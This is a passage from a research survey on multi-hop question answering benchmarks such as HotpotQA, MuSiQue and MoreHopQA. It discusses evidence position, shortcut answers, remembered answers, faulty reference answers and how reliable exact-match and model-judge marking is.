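Moving the evidence from the start to the middle lowered accuracy by 5 points on HotpotQA and 15 on two-hop MuSiQue questions. One possible reason for the smaller drop on HotpotQA is that GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer 41% of its questions with no documents, compared with 14% of MuSiQue's. Separating the documents lowered accuracy by a further 1 to 8 points.

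Accuracy didn't fall with the number of hops in any row. When the evidence was at the start of the prompt, the model did slightly better on four-hop questions than on two-hop ones, though the four-hop questions had fewer distractors (16 instead of 18) and there were only 203 of them. Still, the position of the evidence mattered far more for this model than the number of hops. In an ordinary benchmark, where the documents are in no particular order, a question that needs more documents is more likely to have at least one in a bad position. This could make accuracy fall with hops even if the model reasoned just as well.

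The effect of distance is harder to establish, because moving two documents apart also changes how close at least one of them is to the start or end of the prompt. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, found that accuracy generally fell when they put up to five distractors between the necessary documents. But they kept the last of these at the end of the prompt, so the distractors pushed the others towards the middle.

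Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested the effects of distance and position separately. They divided 18 documents, two of which were needed to answer the question, into beginning, middle and end groups of six. When both needed documents were in the same group, increasing the distance between them from one place to five typically changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. Moving both to another group changed it by much more, up to about 15 points for one model on MuSiQue.

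They then put the two documents in different groups. Ministral 8B scored 29.7% with both at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. They call this the "Weakest Link Effect", meaning that the worst-placed document determines accuracy. That claim is a little too strong, since 21.5% is about halfway between the average and the weaker score, but a badly placed document evidently lowers accuracy more than a well-placed one raises it. Qwen2.5 14B's results follow the same pattern.

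To see whether models were overlooking documents or failing to combine them, Zhang, Meng and Collier told the models which two documents to use. With both documents in the last group, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model. They interpret the gain as evidence that overlooking is the main bottleneck, but treat it as an upper bound on the effect of overlooking because the hint also cuts the problem from 18 documents to two. Most errors remained even with the hint. Qwen2.5 14B scored 27.6% without it, so even an 11-point gain would leave the model wrong on more than 60% of questions by exact match.

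The order of the documents matters less. Language models process text from left to right, so if the document for the second hop comes first, a model reads it before it has identified the bridge entity. Huang and colleagues tested the necessary documents in hop order and in reverse. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B with chain of thought answered 36.2% of questions correctly when the documents were in their original order. Hop order raised accuracy by 2 points, and reverse order lowered it by 2. For most of the other models, the differences were no larger.

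Most of these models are now old or small. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two open models that Baker and colleagues tested, MPT-7B and Llama 2 7B, date from 2023. Zhang, Meng and Collier found that Qwen3 8B, also a small model, did about as well in its reasoning mode with 16 distractors as with only the two necessary documents.

Larger models are less sensitive too. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five datasets, with 500 questions from HotpotQA. The models received between 5 and 100 search results in three different orders. Every model scored above 75% on each of three measures of robustness, one of which is how often a model does at least as well with more documents as with any smaller number. A model scoring 75% on that measure would do worse with a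 larger set than with some smaller one a quarter of the time, so extra documents can still hurt. But position effects of 15 points, measured on older or smaller models, are a poor guide to what a current model loses on HotpotQA's ten short paragraphs.

### Can step-by-step retrieval beat perfect evidence?

Missing documents and distractors are not the only problems, because models can do better when they search for passages than when they are given exactly the right ones. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested 11 models on 1,186 questions with one to four hops from Khodadad and colleagues' chemistry benchmark. On average, the models answered 37.2% correctly from memory, 69.1% when they received all the necessary passages at once, and 80.9% when they searched step by step, with up to five rounds of retrieval.

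In the step-by-step condition, models wrote down what they had learned before each new search, which let models that normally answer at once reason in writing. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens when it received all the evidence and 449 when it searched. Astaraki and colleagues therefore added a condition in which three models received all the evidence and an instruction to reason step by step.

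| Model | All evidence at once | All evidence, told to reason step by step | Step-by-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction alone produced about 80% of the gain. Step-by-step retrieval was still 3 to 4 points better for all three models. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this to the model dealing with a little evidence at a time. The searches may also have found useful passages outside the ideal set, such as one giving another name for a compound.

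The models did poorly even when given only the necessary passages, and the amount of text can't explain this. Those passages averaged 188 tokens each, so even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens and no distractor documents. The models often failed to combine the facts until they wrote out the steps. So when a benchmark supplies the documents, a drop in direct-answer accuracy as hops increase may be poor evidence of how well models read.

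When the models searched, their accuracy on questions they couldn't answer from memory was 77.9% if the searches covered every hop and 49.2% if they missed at least one. Astaraki and colleagues still attribute most errors to failures in combining the evidence, because the retrieved text contained the correct answer in 87.3% of the wrong cases.

This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that a necessary passage was missing for most wrong answers. The two studies use different questions and models, and they also sort errors by different rules, so neither percentage means much without the rule used to produce it. Suppose an agent retrieves a passage about Helen Pitts Douglass but none about who published The North Star, and gives the wrong name. Wei and colleagues would count this as missing evidence because one of the two passages is absent. Astaraki and colleagues would count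 it as a failure to combine evidence because the answer was in the text the agent had retrieved.

The chemistry results also suggest that questions with more hops are harder even when the documents are ideal. With all the evidence supplied at once, none of the 11 models could answer 8 of the one-hop questions, 21 of the two-hop, 15 of the three-hop and 29 of the four-hop. With step-by-step retrieval, those numbers fell to 0, 4, 4 and 13. Some of these questions may be faulty, but faults alone wouldn't explain why models could answer so many of them by searching. Several models, GPT-5 most of all, were also more likely to stop searching too early on longer chains.

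These counts support the earlier doubt about Khodadad and colleagues' flat curve. With ideal evidence, the kind of question they filtered out is more than three times as common at four hops as at one.

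## Do the questions really need all their hops?

Errors can compound only over hops that a model has to take, and many multi-hop questions have a shortcut. One HotpotQA question asks for the satirical novel that made the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect" famous. The intended first hop is to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and the second is to find his novel, "Slaughterhouse-Five". But as Trivedi and colleagues point out in the MuSiQue paper, the paragraphs that come with the question mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. A model can pick out that novel without working out who wrote "Armageddon in Retrospect", so getting the author wrong need not make its answer wrong.

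They compare this with a question of the same form whose paragraphs offer three possible novels. To answer that one, a model has to know which author the question means, so a mistake at the first hop leads to a wrong answer. If a benchmark contains many questions like the one about Vonnegut, models will seem better at linking facts than they are, and their accuracy will fall less than it should as the number of hops rises.

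### One paragraph was often enough

Three studies from 2019 and 2020 measured how many HotpotQA questions can be answered without all their hops. The models they used are very old now, but the questions haven't changed.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to read each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, so it couldn't combine them. For each paragraph, the model gave an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model still had a token F1 of 67.1 on the development set, while the best system on the leaderboard at the time, which could combine paragraphs, had just under 70 on the test set.

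People could also answer bridge questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions with only the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors. The students' F1 was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for other students who had all ten paragraphs.

To find out why, Min and colleagues read 100 bridge questions along with their paragraphs:

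- 27 needed both hops.
- 35 had weak distractors. One asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.
- 26 had more clues than a reader needs. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description adds nothing.
- 8 were plain single-hop questions, such as when a certain album came out.
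- 4 had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

Yang and colleagues had classed 92 of the 100 questions in their own sample as multi-hop. The two counts are less contradictory than they look, because Yang and colleagues sorted questions by the reasoning they require, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader given these particular paragraphs could answer without that reasoning.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues' rules classified 45% of them as needing both articles and another 36% as possibly needing both. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on these. Since bridge questions make up about 80% of the benchmark, combining the figures for both question types suggests that only 31% to 38% of HotpotQA questions need both hops in the distractor setting.

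Better distractors seem to be only a partial remedy. When Min and colleagues replaced the original eight with the paragraphs most likely to fool their model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model on distractors of the same kind, its F1 rose to 60.1.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored every sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random picking. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% overstates how often the model could answer the question. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence that gives the answer, Delhi, contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it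 by matching words.

Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw the question and the options but no documents got 68% right, and a similar model with the documents got 70%. The wrong options were random names from the paragraphs, so a model could rule out every person on the list when the answer had to be a city. More carefully chosen options would have made it harder to answer without the documents, but a multiple-choice benchmark still needs a no-document score beside its main one.

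These results show that a limited model can do well, but an ordinary model might still be linking the facts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of an ordinary model's score it could have earned without linking anything. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning. The test works like this:

1. Remove one of the two necessary paragraphs and ask the question.
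2. Put it back, remove the other one, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers the model is more confident about.
4. If that answer is right, and the model also answers the original question correctly, count the credit as obtainable without linking the paragraphs.

XLNet, a stronger language model than BERT, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that remained after the test. The 2018 baseline had a much lower total but kept roughly the same number of points, so most of the apparent progress in two years had come from better use of shortcuts.

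The other 54 points are an upper estimate of cheating, because a model that can guess the answer from one paragraph may still link both paragraphs when it has them. It may also have memorized the missing fact and link it correctly to the paragraph it is given. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to such a model.

### When the shortcut beats the full chain

Trivedi and colleagues argue in the MuSiQue paper that shortcuts matter more as chains get longer. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it gets all k hops right with probability at most p^k, the independence baseline. Suppose it can also answer the last sub-question without the earlier answers, with probability r. Because this shortcut skips the chain, r doesn't fall as k grows.

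With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the shortcut becomes the better strategy at four hops:

| Hops | Full chain (0.8^k) | Shortcut | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 26% | 50% | 50% |

The accuracy of a model that always uses the better strategy would drop slightly at first and then level off. A researcher who saw only the last column could conclude that errors stop compounding after three hops, when the model has actually stopped following the chain. A benchmark rewards taking every hop only if r is below p^k. This gets harder as questions get longer, since at six hops r would have to be under 26%.

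MuSiQue's own results look a little like this table. One of the paper's models splits a question into sub-questions and answers them one at a time. Its F1 was 57.9 at two hops, 47.9 at three and 28.1 at four. If we treat F1 as a success rate, that is 76%, 78% and 73% per hop, so a constant rate of about 75% fits fairly well. Another model reads the question and all the paragraphs together and answers in one step. Its F1 was about 42 at every hop count, worse than the step-by-step model on two-hop questions but better on four-hop ones.

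Shortcuts could explain some of the level line, but probably not all of it, because a model limited to one paragraph averaged only 32 on MuSiQue. Some of the step-by-step model's decline came from splitting questions badly, since its overall F1 rose by 9.4 points when it received the correct sub-questions.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues wanted a benchmark in which no sub-question has an answer that a model can find without the earlier ones. They built it from the bottom up:

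1. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and dropped any that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since those were probably faulty.
2. They paired two questions when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to Sam Nujoma, and so to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. They hid the linking name, leaving a question like "Who succeeded [blank]?", and gave it to models with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the pair was no good. They also dropped pairs in which models could answer the opening question with no paragraph at all.
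4. They joined the surviving pairs into questions with up to four hops, and divided them so that no test question shared a sub-question, an answer or a supporting paragraph with the training set.
5. They added distractors until each question had 20 paragraphs. These came from the paragraphs that support other single-hop questions in the collection, so a model couldn't spot the useful ones by their style.
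6. Crowd workers checked the links and wrote each chain as one natural question.

Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions passed the hidden-name test in step 3. To see what each measure contributed, the team rebuilt the benchmark without that measure and retested two models, scoring them by answer F1.

| Version of MuSiQue | Model limited to one paragraph | Model that reads everything |
|---|---|---|
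| As published | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the hidden-name test | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With overlap between training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| With distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |

Without the hidden-name test, reading the other 19 paragraphs was worth just 1.4 points. Chains of that kind would say almost nothing about compounding, however many hops they had. (A language model instead of crowd workers wrote the questions for that version, which may account for a little of the difference.)

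The published benchmark is much harder for models than HotpotQA but only a little harder for people. To compare the two fairly, the team trained its models on 20,000 questions from each.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model limited to one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model given only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
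| Model given only the paragraphs, without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

The gap between people and the best model is 28 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that wasn't shown the question could still score 50, apparently because it could identify likely answers from the paragraphs alone.

Some shortcuts remain in MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the hidden-name test on the development set, using models trained on the finished benchmark, 79% of the follow-up questions passed, so models could still answer about a fifth of them without the earlier answer.

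A second version of the benchmark catches more of these cases by giving every question an unanswerable twin, an idea from a 2020 study by Trivedi and colleagues. To make a twin for MuSiQue, the team picks one sub-question at random and makes sure that its answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. The wording of the full question stays the same. A model has to say whether each version is answerable, and gets credit only if it is right about both. A model that jumps straight to the last hop will not distinguish the two versions. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's F1 on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the F1 of the model that first selects relevant paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

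The twins' labels aren't perfect either. One team member checked 50 questions by hand and agreed with the "answerable" or "unanswerable" label on 45. If that sample is typical, even a perfect reader would lose several points to wrong labels.

### Did larger models stop using shortcuts?

It isn't clear that larger models stopped taking shortcuts. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) identify the weak point of older benchmarks as answers that could be copied from the supplied text. They took two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and added a step that changes the answer into something the text doesn't contain. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" becomes a question about the date one week later.

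They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 of these questions, with only the two necessary paragraphs and no distractors. Its best exact-match score was 73.3, and people averaged 84.3. The extra step lowered GPT-4's score by up to 26 points compared with the original two-hop questions, and the smaller Mistral 7B's by up to 54. We can't attribute these drops to the additional hop alone, because the new step also requires a different skill, such as counting repeated letters in a name.

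In 28.7% of cases, GPT-4 got the original two-hop question right but failed at least one of its two sub-questions when they were asked separately. Schnitzler and colleagues call this "shortcut reasoning" and conclude that GPT-4 relies on it heavily. Llama 3 70B did it less often (19.3%), though it was the weaker model overall.

Some of those cases probably have another explanation. Schnitzler and colleagues counted a sub-answer as wrong if it wasn't an exact match, so GPT-4 could have found the right bridge entity, called it by a longer name, and then used it correctly. An independence baseline computed from such sub-question scores will be too low, and the model will appear to beat it.

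### Questions that a model failed to answer

Benchmark designers often run a current model on their candidate questions and throw out the ones it solves. Yang and colleagues kept such questions in HotpotQA for training but excluded them from the evaluation sets. They first moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into the training set, then trained a model on the rest. The model could answer 60% of the rest with confidence, so they moved those into the training set too. All the development and test questions come from the remaining 40%.

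So the questions that Min and colleagues solved from one paragraph had remained after two attempts to remove the easy ones. The procedure also changed the mix of questions. Those asking for an entity that fits two descriptions make up 32% of the set the 2018 model could answer and 15% of the development set.

This kind of filtering lowers scores and tends to flatten the curve of accuracy against hops. Suppose the filtering model gets each hop right 90% of the time. It solves 81 of 100 two-hop questions and 66 of 100 four-hop questions, and the designers keep the other 19 and 34. A new model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes will still score 81% and 66% on the remaining questions, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes will score zero at both lengths. Real models fall somewhere in between. Filtering also leaves more long questions than short ones, which lowers any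 average over the whole benchmark.

A hop's position in the chain also matters. In Omanic, for example, filtering may have favoured questions with hard last hops. MuSiQue filtered pairs of sub-questions rather than whole questions, but it used transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, which could have made the benchmark unfairly hard for transformers in particular. To check this, MuSiQue also tested an older type of network, which did far worse (an F1 of 13.6).

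### Answers remembered from training

A model that learned the answer in training doesn't need the documents or the chain of hops. The question-only scores in the table above come from a small model trained for the purpose, and larger models have learned much more. Baker and colleagues found that even GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer many HotpotQA questions without documents, and current models can probably answer more.

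Some correct answers without documents are legitimate, since a model may recall both hops, first that Andrew Wood sang in Mother Love Bone and then the name of his earlier band. But HotpotQA's development questions and answers have been public since 2018, and a model may have seen them in training. A score without documents can't distinguish recalled facts from recalled questions. Exposure to the questions could raise scores a lot. In a MuSiQue experiment where training and test questions shared sub-questions and answers, a model that saw only the paragraphs, and not the question, had an F1 of 69.5. MuSiQue's careful split prevents this for models trained on MuSiQue alone, but not for models trained on much of the web, where its five source datasets are also available.

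Remembered answers flatten the curve, as other shortcuts do. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40% of questions, regardless of length, and works through the rest with 90% accuracy per hop. It would score 89% at two hops and 79% at four, a loss of about 9 points, compared with 15 if it worked through every question. If the model remembers fewer answers to longer questions, as in the chemistry benchmark, the curve gets steeper instead. A benchmark therefore needs a no-document score for each number of hops rather than a single average.

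### Faults in the reference answers

Mistakes in a benchmark compound just like mistakes in a model. If 2% of sub-questions have a wrong reference answer, and each one makes the final reference answer wrong, then the final answer is correct for 96% of two-hop questions, 94% of three-hop questions and 92% of four-hop questions. A perfect model would score 92% at four hops, and its accuracy would fall with each added hop exactly as if it made a mistake at 2% of hops.

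Trivedi and colleagues warn about this in the MuSiQue paper, and it is why they removed single-hop questions that no model could answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* proves the same point for training data. When a model's answers to small problems are combined by a valid rule into a label for a bigger problem, any error in those answers carries over to the label.

MuSiQue still has faulty questions. Schnitzler and colleagues give three examples from its two-hop questions. One asks who founded the company that distributed the film "UHF". The reference answer is Mike Medavoy, but he was only one of the founders of Orion Pictures. Another asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a 1966 film, without identifying the cast member. The reference answer is John Alderton, husband of Pauline Collins. The supporting paragraph lists Collins and Alderton as actors in another film but doesn't mention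 that they are married.

Only 34 of 226 candidate questions from MuSiQue were kept for extension, mainly because the others had more than one acceptable answer. Many of those others were not mistakes, since the count includes questions for which MuSiQue itself lists alternative names. But ambiguity does get worse with more hops. If two people fit the description at the first hop, each can lead to a different final answer, and the benchmark accepts only one.

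A large share of the apparent errors on HotpotQA come from faulty reference answers. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) had a small model answer HotpotQA questions through sub-questions written by people, then examined 50 of its errors. In 21 cases (42%), the model's answer was acceptable but missing from the benchmark, such as "Kevin Pollak" when the reference was "Kevin Elliot Pollak". In 20 cases, a mistake at an earlier step carried through to the end, and in the other 9 the model went wrong at the last step.

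Inherited mistakes account for 40% of all the errors (20 of 50), but 69% (20 of 29) if we leave out the 21 cases that weren't the model's fault. The sample is small, the model is weak, and this method passes each answer directly to the next step, which makes it easy for mistakes to spread. But a researcher who measures propagation without first checking the references will underestimate it.

Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly makes wrong reference answers more common among those that remain. A model rarely matches a wrong reference answer, so nearly all the faulty questions stay in the dataset. If 2% of questions are faulty and the filter removes the 60% that the model answers correctly, the faulty share rises to 5%. Min and colleagues found wrong or ambiguous answers in 4 of 100 bridge questions from the development set, which is about what this would produce. Filtering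 with a better model removes more of the sound questions but still leaves the faulty ones, so the faulty share grows as models improve.

### What a hop count means

A hop count usually records how the designers built a question, and a solver may need fewer hops. MuSiQue's count is the number of single-hop questions in the chain, and HotpotQA's is two because its crowd workers were shown two paragraphs. In MuSiQue's three-hop question about Billy Giles, anyone who knows that people in Belfast use pounds can skip the hop to Northern Ireland.

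Unnecessary hops make models look better at long chains than they are. Suppose a model gets 80% of necessary hops right, and a quarter of all labeled hops, scattered at random, are unnecessary. The model then gets past each labeled hop 85% of the time on average, so it scores 52% on questions labeled as four-hop. If all four hops were necessary and errors were independent, it would score 41%. A researcher who assumed that every labeled hop was necessary might attribute the 11-point difference to the model correcting its own mistakes.

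The labeled number of hops can also be too low. MoreHopQA may label counting the repeated letters in someone's first name as one step, but the model has to recall the spelling, compare the letters and keep a tally. Hop counts are therefore reliable only for comparing questions built in the same way.

If a benchmark supplies its documents, its designers can check a question's labeled number of hops by removing the supposedly necessary documents one at a time, as in the 2020 study of disconnected reasoning. If models do equally well without a document, its hop shouldn't count. This check can miss a hop that a model performs from memory, so it works best on recent or invented facts. Invented facts also rule out most remembered answers, which gives Wan and colleagues' fictitious people and companies one advantage over questions based on Wikipedia.

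## When do strict and free-form marking give different results?

Even when a question is sound and its reference answer is right, a model's score depends on the form of answer researchers ask for (an option letter, a short phrase or free text) and the rule they use to mark it. Researchers usually mark short phrases by exact match or token F1, and free text by containment match or a model judge, so the two choices are easy to confuse. When a model scores 73% on one measure and 15% on another, the difference could come from either choice.

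A marking rule that makes the same share of mistakes at every number of hops only shifts the accuracy curve up or down. If the rule's mistakes become more common as questions need more hops or as models write more, it creates or hides a decline in accuracy.

### Omanic under three measures

Gu and colleagues asked the Omanic questions in two forms. In the first, the model picks one of four options. In the second, it writes its own answer without options, and a program marks that answer by exact match and token F1. The table shows percentages, with direct answers before the arrow and chain of thought after it.

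| Model | Multiple choice | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49 → 71 | 23 → 27 | 32 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 → 73 | 21 → 15 | 37 → 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45 → 73 | 23 → 24 | 32 → 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49 → 72 | 18 → 36 | 26 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 → 55 | 18 → 28 | 25 → 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76 → 73 | 2 → 41 | 14 → 51 |

Chain of thought raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy by 18 points but lowered its exact-match score by 6 points. Gu and colleagues read its responses and found them long (1,812 tokens on average, against 451 for GPT-5.4), with the answer often buried in prose although the prompt asked for it on a separate line. They conclude that the exact-match score fell because the program failed to extract the answers, not because Claude's reasoning got worse.

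They are probably right about the reasoning, but length alone can't explain the low score. Qwen3-Max wrote 4,841 tokens on average and had the best exact match of the first four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version, wrote 1,379 tokens and scored 44%. The program also can't have compared long passages with the reference every time, because a two-word reference inside a 200-word passage gets a token F1 of only about 2%. Claude's average was 32%, and about half of that came from answers that matched only partly. So some of its lost marks may come from short answers with a few extra words. Marking the same responses with a model judge would show how many were right.

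The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Chain of thought seems to hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8 points on multiple choice but helps it by 10 on exact match. Gu and colleagues don't explain this. The model's multiple-choice accuracy on the first sub-question also fell, from 92% to 81%, and it is hard to see why writing out steps would make a single-fact question that much harder. More likely, some of its long responses never reached the required last line, "The answer is X".

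The distilled DeepSeek model is the most extreme case. When asked for the answer alone, it picked the right option 76% of the time but matched the reference exactly only 2% of the time. Chain of thought lowered its option accuracy by 3 points but raised its exact-match score by 40 points.

These comparisons can't show how much the marking rule matters, because multiple choice and exact match differ in format as well as marking rule. Only exact match and token F1 score the same answers, and they differ by 7 to 17 points in the table.

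Options also make the task easier. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, Claude's 73% means that it knew the answer to about 64% of the questions, which is still far above 15%. Some of the remaining gap must come from the help the options give, as in the "Candida" question. Claude Opus 4.5 with chain of thought had the highest exact match score, 45%, but it still scored much higher on multiple choice, at 77%. Researchers could separate the effect of the options from that of the marking rule by having one judge mark answers to the same questions with and without options.

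### An audit of the data-room scores

Sánchez checks a marking program on multi-hop questions, which few studies do. The data-room study marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer or a listed alternative, but the lists of alternatives were incomplete.

The marking program didn't match a date in figures with the same date in words, "$8.4M" with "$8.4 million", or a company's stock ticker with its legal name. When Sánchez added only these equivalences, 46 answers on 10 questions, about 3% of all the answers, changed from wrong to right. No answer could change the other way, because the new rule accepts everything the old one did.

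To check for errors in both directions, an automated second marker went over the scores, and Sánchez then reviewed 84 answers without seeing the model, the condition or either verdict. The review had three main results:

- Where the program and the second marker agreed, the review confirmed all 39 verdicts (25 passes and 14 failures). With only 25 passes checked, up to about 13% of passes could still be wrong.
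- Where the second marker accepted an answer that the program had rejected, it was too lenient in 4 of 34 cases.
- One question's reference included a detail that the question didn't ask for. The program passed 12 of the 36 answers to it, all from three models that happened to mention the detail. The other three models scored zero.

The third result shows that one faulty reference can make some models look better than others. The review also found the two questions that conflict with their own documents. Sánchez left the published scores as they were and tested how much the conclusions changed under other reasonable choices.

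| Finding | Original marking | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Models that clearly did worse with buried evidence | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Wrong answers given with a stated confidence of 80 or more (out of 100) | 72% | About 50% |
| Questions missed by most models, as a share of those missed by at least one | 47% | 14% |

The first change came from removing the two faulty questions, and the other two changes came from the second marker's provisional scores. Each time, the results changed in size but not in direction. Models still gave many wrong answers with high confidence and still tended to fail on the same questions. No ranking of the models was reliable under any marking.

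Sánchez did not break down the re-marked results by number of hops, but the 46 changed answers put a rough limit on how much re-marking could raise accuracy at five hops. Only seven questions have five hops, so at least three of the ten affected questions are shorter, and at most 43 of the changes can be at five hops. If all 43 were at five hops, average accuracy there over both conditions would rise from 62% to 79%, still far below the 99% at two hops. The documented wording problems therefore can't explain the whole decline, though a more lenient rule might change more answers.

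Wording problems don't clearly get worse with more hops in this test, either. Sánchez lists 22 questions where part of the reference answer doesn't appear word for word in the documents. They make up 4 of the 8 two-hop questions, 5 of the 9 three-hop, 10 of the 17 four-hop and 3 of the 7 five-hop.

### How reliable are model judges?

Model judges are supposed to solve the wording problem, and they can change HotpotQA scores a great deal. In *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning*, Li, Saparina and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B only the supporting sentences for 600 bridge questions. GPT-5-mini judged 91% of its answers correct. In a similar test by Nahid and Rafiei, the much larger GPT-4o scored 65% by exact match. The questions and prompts differ, but a model that small is unlikely to read a few sentences better than GPT-4o, so the marking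 method probably explains most of the gap.

The 91% figure could still be wrong. Li and colleagues took their judge's prompt from an earlier study of how much models know, which found that the judge agreed with people 98% of the time. Neither they nor the other studies discussed here repeated that check on HotpotQA. The sample questions in the prompt each ask for a single fact, and some of the sample verdicts are generous. For example, one accepts "20th century" where the reference is "20th-century philosophy". This may be reasonable for that question, but a judge that learns to accept incomplete answers could also accept an answer from a model that stops one hop short.

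Agreement between judges is easier to measure. In their tests with search results, Cao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. If it didn't, three judges (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on it. On HotpotQA and two other question-answering datasets combined, pairs of judges agreed on 90% to 95% of answers.

The judges may agree less often on hard cases than they do overall. The comparison covers 610,500 answers, the same number that the 11 models gave in the main experiment, which suggests that the judges marked every answer, including the easy ones that contained the reference. Judges can also agree and all be wrong. The vote only considers answers that containment match has rejected, so it can't catch a wrong answer that contains the reference.

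*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts. It gave five judge models five versions of each prompt, all meant to ask for the same thing. The judges rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. The data included 1,000 HotpotQA questions, but the results combine them with other question-answering datasets.

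The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the ratings always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Kappa was 0.89 when judges got the same prompt five times and 0.80 when people marked answers using the reworded instructions. When judges rated correctness using the five versions, kappa averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B.

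These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a judge that only decides between right and wrong. Kappa gives a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same weight as one between 1 and 5, and two versions of a prompt could easily disagree on whether a small omission should lower the score by a point. The five versions are also not quite equivalent, because one leaves out the instruction that an answer must not contradict itself and mentions contradictions only when defining the lowest score.

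Still, the prompt's wording can change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues used the five prompts to rank four answering models on SQuAD's single-hop questions, and the models' positions differed in 43% of the comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to last. Each ranking used 100 questions, so the models may have been too close to separate, but a researcher who used one prompt wouldn't see the rankings change.

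Judges are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. All five versions of the correctness prompt tell the judge to treat a possibility as a definite answer, so "perhaps Malfunkshun" should earn full marks. A long response that considers several bands could benefit from this, as it does under containment match. The second marker in the data-room study was also too lenient at times, passing answers that the review later failed.

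A judge usually compares the answer only with the reference, so it will also tend to reject correct answers when the reference is wrong or incomplete. On MuSiQue's "UHF" question, for example, it would probably reject every founder except Mike Medavoy.

Marking each answer with several prompts helps. On three datasets that people had also rated, Subasic and colleagues accepted a score only if more than half of the five prompts gave it. These scores correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.55 to 0.63) than scores from the best single prompt (0.44 to 0.49). But this method drops answers without a majority score, which are probably the hardest to mark.

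The choice of marking rule affects results more when answers are long. Cao and colleagues also tested 50 customer-support questions whose answers run to several sentences. They ranked the 11 models on three measures of robustness, first marking answers by word overlap with the reference and then using judges that counted how many of the reference's facts each answer covered. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45 for the three measures.

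### A benchmark where every rule agreed

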